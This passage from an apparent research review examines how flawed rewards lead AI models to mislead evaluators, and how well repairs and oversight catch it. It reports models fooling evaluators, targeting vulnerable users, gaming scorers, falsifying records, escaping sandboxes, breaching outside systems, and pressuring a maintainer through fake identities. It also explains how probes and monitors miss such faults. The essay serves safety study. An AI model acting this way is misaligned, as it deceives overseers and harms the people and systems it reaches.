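The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise can't be due to RLHF fixing the easy mistakes and leaving the hard ones.

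Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose evaluators approve correct answers 75% of the time (an invented figure). Before RLHF, an approval would have multiplied the odds that a reading answer was correct by 0.75/0.41, or about 1.8. After training on the first reward, it would have multiplied them by 0.75/0.65, or about 1.2.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers.

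When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. Most of the problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from RL itself. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading work when a flawed reward favours it, even if nobody asks for it, but it doesn't show that the models aimed to deceive people.

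Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 43% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They had two options to choose from and three minutes for a long passage. Developers who give experts several hours might do much better. But the models in this study were also weak, and an expert with several hours may be in a similar position when judging a month of work by a far more capable agent.

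### A detector that worked only on a planted fault

A common tool for catching a model's misleading work is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers had already tried one on the "sleeper agents" of Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models trained to write flawed programs whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, which is how often it would rank a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one.

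An improved version of the probe did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own programming model, where the fault had arisen in training.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has to recognize when to write bad code, so its internal activity must differ between those cases and others. The RLHF model didn't have to make that distinction, and it may have had no internal record of which of its programs were wrong. If so, a better probe for deliberate deception wouldn't help much, because the model's errors would look like sincere beliefs. The comparison involves one type of probe and small models, so later methods may do better. Still, a detector's success on planted faults is poor evidence that it would provide the independent check that makes honest work worthwhile.

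### Training on thumbs-up from users

Companies can also train on feedback from users, which costs less than hiring evaluators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the possible effects of this training. The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that period that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

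In one setting, an assistant tries to book a trip and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when the assistant reports the error honestly. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful habits that users wanted to continue, and to agree with extreme political views. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

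The researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible. Only 2% were gullible or overdependent people who would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and to mislead them while giving the others appropriate advice.

This makes the fault hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none of them. A standard test with no such users would never reveal the behaviour, however long it was. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

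They also tried two repairs during training. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about the result, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch. Soares and colleagues had expected that penalizing deception would lead to this kind of substitution.

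The model's written reasoning also didn't reliably reveal what was happening. It usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for an admission of bad intent would usually not have found one. Williams and colleagues call these justifications motivated reasoning, and note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

The study's weakness is that its users were simulated and instructed to reward certain kinds of harmful answer, so it can't show how often real users create this incentive. It does show that a simple training method can find such an incentive quickly, even when the model starts out safety-trained and very few users provide the incentive. Wen and colleagues' study used real people, though in tasks where much less was at stake.

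### Persuasion by instruction

Current models are much better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000.

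On average, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier experiments also found that factual richness matters, but had mixed results on whether tailoring a message to the individual makes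 it more persuasive.

None of this is evidence that models manipulate their own evaluators. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments measure an ability and don't show what a model would do without that instruction. The participants didn't grade the AI's work, and their responses didn't train it. They were also giving opinions about policy, whereas an evaluator can often run a program or check a source. A model can also persuade someone with accurate facts, without misleading them.

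Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A model could therefore easily mislead a human evaluator who relies on a general impression of honesty.

Developers could limit how much a model may write in defence of its work, but this would probably reduce the danger only in part, because the limited AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026 and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading would not help much, because evaluators usually grade work soon after reading it, while the effect is strongest.

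### A planted fault that came out easily

Repair looks easiest in work on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers have since reproduced the effect many times. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found it in every model and subject it tested, with 17% to 35% of answers misaligned.

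Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after the bad training. One that became more active was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better.

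They explain this by proposing that some of the personas a model learns in pre-training are bad. When developers train the model to write insecure code, the easiest adjustment is to act more like a persona that would write such code, and the model picks up that persona's other habits too. This fits the account Marks and colleagues give, but it complicates the hope for a strong prior, because the base model already contains the bad personas that later training can bring out.

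Wang and colleagues then repaired the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code by training it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, with fewer than 150 examples in all, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the figure to 0.5%. So few examples could undo the broad misalignment presumably because training on insecure code had not erased the model's helpful character.

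However, the model repaired with the health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who tested only general conversation would have judged both repairs nearly complete.

Wang and colleagues say their result doesn't show that light training can remove every kind of misaligned behaviour. They knew what the fault was, could easily produce it with prepared questions, and had a copy of the model from just before the bad training. They had also stopped training on insecure code before they began the repair. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, went on rewarding the harmful behaviour, and safety examples had little effect even when they greatly outnumbered the rest. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that repair is much easier once the cause is gone. If an agent's ordinary reward favours misleading work,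 developers have to fix the reward to remove the cause.

OpenAI also did not find the same pattern in every kind of fault. In early tests, it trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models did not show the broad bad behaviour on the usual questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In one such model, the toxic persona feature was more active even though the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The internal comparison could therefore alert developers to faults that their tests miss, although someone would still have to interpret the result.

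Training against such a feature can teach a model to evade it, as with any other detector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another team's method, which penalised activity associated with misalignment. During a second pass through the training data, the model learned to get around the penalty. The paper's own method removes the relevant part of the activity, and the misalignment did not return in a second pass. This is encouraging, but a second pass through one small dataset is a mild test compared with the RL that companies now use.

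### Faults that return with the right cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairs of this kind hold when the prompt resembles the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, far more than OpenAI had needed. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its reply like code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

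Whether this counts as a successful repair depends on how people use the model. A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240, which is far below the rate before the repair but could matter for a system that answers millions of questions. Misalignment this rare is also hard to detect. Even a tester who happened to use the right format would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned answer in 100, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

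Much more of the fault remained when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the bad and good examples together instead of training on them in turn. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% with the code format. Real training data is usually a mixture, so a small number of bad examples could leave a fault that appears only in certain situations. Developers who didn't know about those examples would have little idea which situations to test.

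They found a similar weakness in inoculation prompting, which developers use to stop a bad habit from spreading. During training, the prompt says that the bad behaviour is acceptable or even desired. The model then has less reason to act like a malicious character, since it is only doing what somebody asked. The trained models mostly behaved well without this prompt, but the prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, and so could some harmless prompts with similar wording.

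The problem was smaller when training conditions were closer to those companies use. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the original prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including full written reasoning in the examples also helped, lowering the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in a test with DeepSeek-V3.1. The experiments used fairly small training sets and no RL. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such methods useful, as long as developers don't treat a clean test result as proof of a complete repair.

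Sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they see a hidden trigger, were an earlier and more extreme case. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that this behaviour could survive training on good examples, RL and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Because the researchers had planted both the trigger and the behaviour, they tested whether safety training could remove such a fault, not whether one would arise on its own. The later work suggests that ordinary training can produce something similar by accident. A 2026 study by Théo Lasnier and colleagues offers a partial explanation for why triggers persist. In models trained to switch languages when they see a trigger, the trigger used many of the same parts of the model that normally handle the choice of language. Removing the trigger without damaging something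 useful may therefore be difficult.

### Chat tests and agent tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on the effects of reward hacking in a realistic RL set-up. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the study, models that had learned to cheat on their tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Anthropic then gave them RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misaligned behaviour disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

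This is probably the repair result most relevant to the argument about agents. The fault arose from the kind of reward developers use, and the repair was standard. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the repair had worked. But a model that misbehaved in, for example, 30% of agent tasks before the repair could still have misbehaved in 21% afterwards.

The studies used different models, training methods and tests, so they can't establish that faults from reward hacking are harder to remove than planted ones, even though the insecure-code model retained much less of its fault. A simpler explanation for the difference is that safety training works best in situations like those it covers. If so, developers could remove more of the fault by including agent tasks in the safety training, but they would have to judge the agent's behaviour in those tasks correctly, which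 is harder than judging a short reply.

Preventing the fault worked better than removing it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. The models could still learn to cheat, but doing so led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, some of the remaining misbehaviour may depend on cues that nobody has tested.

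### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most optimistic evidence on repair. In its experiments, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for better safety training to address ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power-seeking. The failures were already present in the models, not planted. The models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

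For each failure, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

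(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model handled 40% of cases well at first and 70% afterwards, it would have closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests, which multiplies the scores together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The agents therefore had to find improvements that worked on every test.

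They made progress on all ten failures. In each case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for closer study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Improvements from optimising for a single test did not carry over to other tests.

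Some of these reductions are modest. In separate runs on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues found that the models didn't get significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but other abilities might have suffered.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, since the people had up to eight hours to write one proposal and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also inflated because it was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. They acknowledge both problems,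 and regard the result as evidence that agents can supply promising ideas for people to develop.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had raised its score in simulated conversations to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can help repair a stronger one. But the method was optimised for the same ten failures that the test measured, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves otherwise.

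### When the repairer has an evaluator

The automated researchers were themselves agents trying to raise a score. Another model reviewed their plans and code before each attempt, and a monitor later searched 1,601 records of their work for cheating and found it in 39 (2.4%). In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules.

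Nobody had planted this behaviour or told the agents to deceive anyone, so it is better evidence of a disposition to mislead evaluators than the persuasion experiments are. But it occurred in only about 0.5% of the records, and none of the eight attempts produced one of the three best methods for its failure. The count includes only attempts the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might try harder to avoid detection.

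A repair could also fail without any cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves vague questions whose answers people find hard to judge. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system they had failed to repair. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing failures that existing tests can measure. They accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

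Misleading an evaluator may be among the hardest faults to test for well. Wen and colleagues could measure it because their questions had known answers. For work whose quality only people can judge, the test would depend on the same judgement that the agent may have learned to mislead. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their repairs would survive extensive RL on other tasks. Most of their tests took minutes, while some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. The experiments give developers reason to be confident about repairing faults that they can define and measure easily, once they stop rewarding those faults.

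### The main studies compared

| Study | Models | Design and sample | Main result | Origin of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B | RLHF, then 45 people judged answers to 250 questions per task | Evaluators accepted 24.1 points more wrong answers in reading and 18.3 points more in programming | Arose in training |
| Williams and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with checks on Gemma-2 | Training on simulated user feedback, from 128,000 opening prompts | Models targeted vulnerable users even when these were 2% of the total | Arose from feedback designed to be exploitable |
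| Hackenburg and colleagues | Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | AI told to persuade, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (all conditions) | AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did | None studied |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Models with a hidden trigger | Several kinds of safety training applied to the models | The triggered behaviour could survive all of them | Planted |
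| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 insecure-code examples, then secure code; 44 test questions | Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with fewer than 150 examples | Planted |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic models that had learned to reward hack | Safety training on chat prompts, then chat and agent tests | Misalignment vanished from chat tests, but up to 70% remained on some agent tests | Arose from reward hacking |
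| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o (repair test) | Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples; 8 questions with 100 answers each, for 3 training runs | 0.41% misaligned answers with a cue from the bad training, almost none without it | Planted |
| Chen and colleagues | Five open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters | Automated search for repairs to ten failures; 1,601 methods | All ten failures became less common, including on unseen tests | Already present in the models |

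## Incidents that tested correction, 2025 and 2026

In the repair experiments, researchers usually knew what the fault was before they began. When a company's own model goes wrong, somebody has to discover the fault first, sometimes after millions of people have started using the model. This section compares the cases by asking whether the system influenced the people who judged it, who noticed the fault, what they did about it, and whether the repair held.

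### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

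The model influenced the people who judged it at two stages. Users' ratings helped train it, and the apparent approval of a small group of users who tried it before launch helped get it released. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures users' approval is a poor check on a model trained to win that approval, since answers that earn undeserved approval in training will probably earn it in the trial too.

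Training on approval can be enough to make a model agree with its users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. GPT-4o's behavior therefore doesn't imply that it intended to win anyone over.

Users noticed within days. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights. Restoring them removed the update but didn't test whether further training could have made the updated model less sycophantic. The repair also depended on many people seeing the fault. A model that misled only a vulnerable 2% of users, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, would have drawn far fewer complaints.

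When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to the older model protested. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company had removed GPT-4o to make way for a successor, not to correct a fault, and had already withdrawn the sycophantic April version. Still, users' attachment made the model harder to withdraw, whether or not its training had aimed to produce that attachment. A company that found a serious fault in a popular model could face the same protests, probably from people who doubted that the fault was real.

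### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release.

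OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. The table follows the chronology in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Unauthorised activity continued through June |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
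| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigators found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and began containment |

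The early July repair failed almost at once. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again, then exploited a flaw the repair hadn't covered. OpenAI had fixed a server but hadn't changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The leaders responsible for incident response also hadn't understood how much the message board mattered.

The staff had accurate evidence but underestimated it, so the first part of correction, noticing the fault, failed without any agent deceiving or manipulating them.

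OpenAI was still able to stop the system. After July 20, it shut down ExploitGym and then the whole family of research models, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found one more low-traffic version and shut that down too. But the first intrusion into Hugging Face had happened on July 11, so for nine days nobody knew there was a reason to shut anything down.

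OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made this judgement, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new attack.

### Agents and their automated scorer

A program scored the agents' attempts. Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, and agents that couldn't solve a task looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

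Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. For about 60%, the main motive was to get access to the scorer or information about it, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model did the sorting, METR had no time to check it carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

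The difference matters because an answer key helps with only one test, while knowledge of the scorer could help an agent get undeserved credit on any task. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully from the start. The check they imagined changed their best strategy without making them honest, as Cotra had argued many countermeasures would.

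About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records always concerned the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI likewise reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. These findings are fairly good evidence of what most of the agents were doing that week. But METR warned that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, although METR would have expected to see some half-successful attempts along the way.

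METR's own judgement depended heavily on AI. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocuous description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by Sol but wasn't confident that it would have detected any.

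The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact confidential information, and the investigation did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident. METR took no payment. It says that its wish to keep developers willing to invite outsiders affected some decisions about wording, but that it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's search of its training records supports the claim that flawed rewards can produce this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, although nobody had deliberately trained for either.

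OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's products. This is encouraging for controlling agents through scaffolds, but instructions don't remove what RL has reinforced in the weights, and the behavior may return when somebody runs the model without them. OpenAI's plans for the weights themselves include more safety material in pretraining, and rewards for honesty and staying within bounds during RL. Its August report described these as work in progress, so it couldn't yet show whether the changes would last.

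### A maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an agent that tried to influence a person directly. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

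In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several made-up identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

In this case, the agent tried to influence the maintainer and failed. Like many evaluators, he had to decide whether an agent's work was acceptable, though he wasn't strictly an evaluator because his verdict neither trained the model nor decided its release. He could inspect the code instead of relying on what its supporters wrote. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

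AISI's security team found the problem separately on July 28, after general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, and AISI was not monitoring the exercise live. AISI has since announced live monitoring, tighter internet controls and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. These measures change the test conditions, and only Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5, so the incident provides little evidence about how well the model itself can be repaired.

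Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the case is evidence about disposition as well as ability. But it consists of one main line of activity by one agent, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the 10 runs aren't independent. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that the task was impossible by permitted means. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

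### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI shut down its research model in July, then paused more of its work in September 2026 after another agent slipped through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI stopped that run and temporarily halted training, evaluation and other use of its most capable systems wherever they had access to tools. It had described stricter network isolation in its August report, but its containment still had at least one gap a month later. This time, however, OpenAI stopped work soon after the escape, without waiting for a victim to announce a breach.

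On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

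Digital Trends reports that the same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within bounds. A developer who rewards agents for finishing hard tasks should expect this difficulty, because an agent can often finish more of them by ignoring a limit.

In this case OpenAI's own testers noticed the fault before the public did, and the company gave up a planned launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and similar faults as reasons to block a release even when other measurements looked good. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, and it is good evidence that a leading developer could still notice a fault in a very capable agent and stop its release despite a commercial reason to go ahead.

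A pass is much weaker evidence about a model that can fool the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a clumsily deceptive one passes 20% of the time. A pass then cuts the odds that a model is clumsily deceptive rather than honest to about a fifth of their earlier value. If a skilfully deceptive model recognises the tests and also passes 95% of the time, a pass does not change the odds that a model is skilfully deceptive rather than honest. OpenAI therefore learned something definite when GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and will learn less if a later model passes.

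That later model may share much with the one OpenAI shelved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults, and use RL to reward the right behaviour. Whether this further training works will depend on whether OpenAI's evaluators can tell an accurate account of an agent's work from one that only sounds accurate.

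### Incidents that nobody records

The list includes only cases that somebody noticed. A model that successfully deceived its evaluators would be missing from it, because it would look like an ordinary model that had passed its tests. We therefore can't tell from the list what share of deceptions developers catch.

The selection also distorts what kind of deception we see. Suppose there are 100 clumsy deceptions, of which evaluators catch 90%, and 100 skilful ones, of which they catch 5%. The record would contain 90 clumsy cases and 5 skilful ones, so a reader would conclude that about 95% of deceptions are clumsy, when the true figure is half. If models then became more skilful, recorded incidents could fall while deceptions rose.

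There are signs that the record is incomplete. According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face breach that its agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, among other targets, and had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites more than 50 times. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past actions in late September and said it might find more incidents. AISI has begun a similar audit of its old evaluations. Many of these incidents may have involved no deception. They show that even fairly open misbehaviour can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

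METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A growing count of such cases is hard to interpret, because it could reflect worse behaviour or better searching. METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically, and wants outside experts with access to the models and their training data to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

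A second, independent search would also help estimate how many incidents the first one missed. If one team finds 20 incidents in a set of records, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's cases. Its 15 are then probably about half of the total, which suggests about 30 incidents, 5 of which neither team found. The estimate assumes every incident is equally easy to find and the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same deceptions, and the estimate will be too low.
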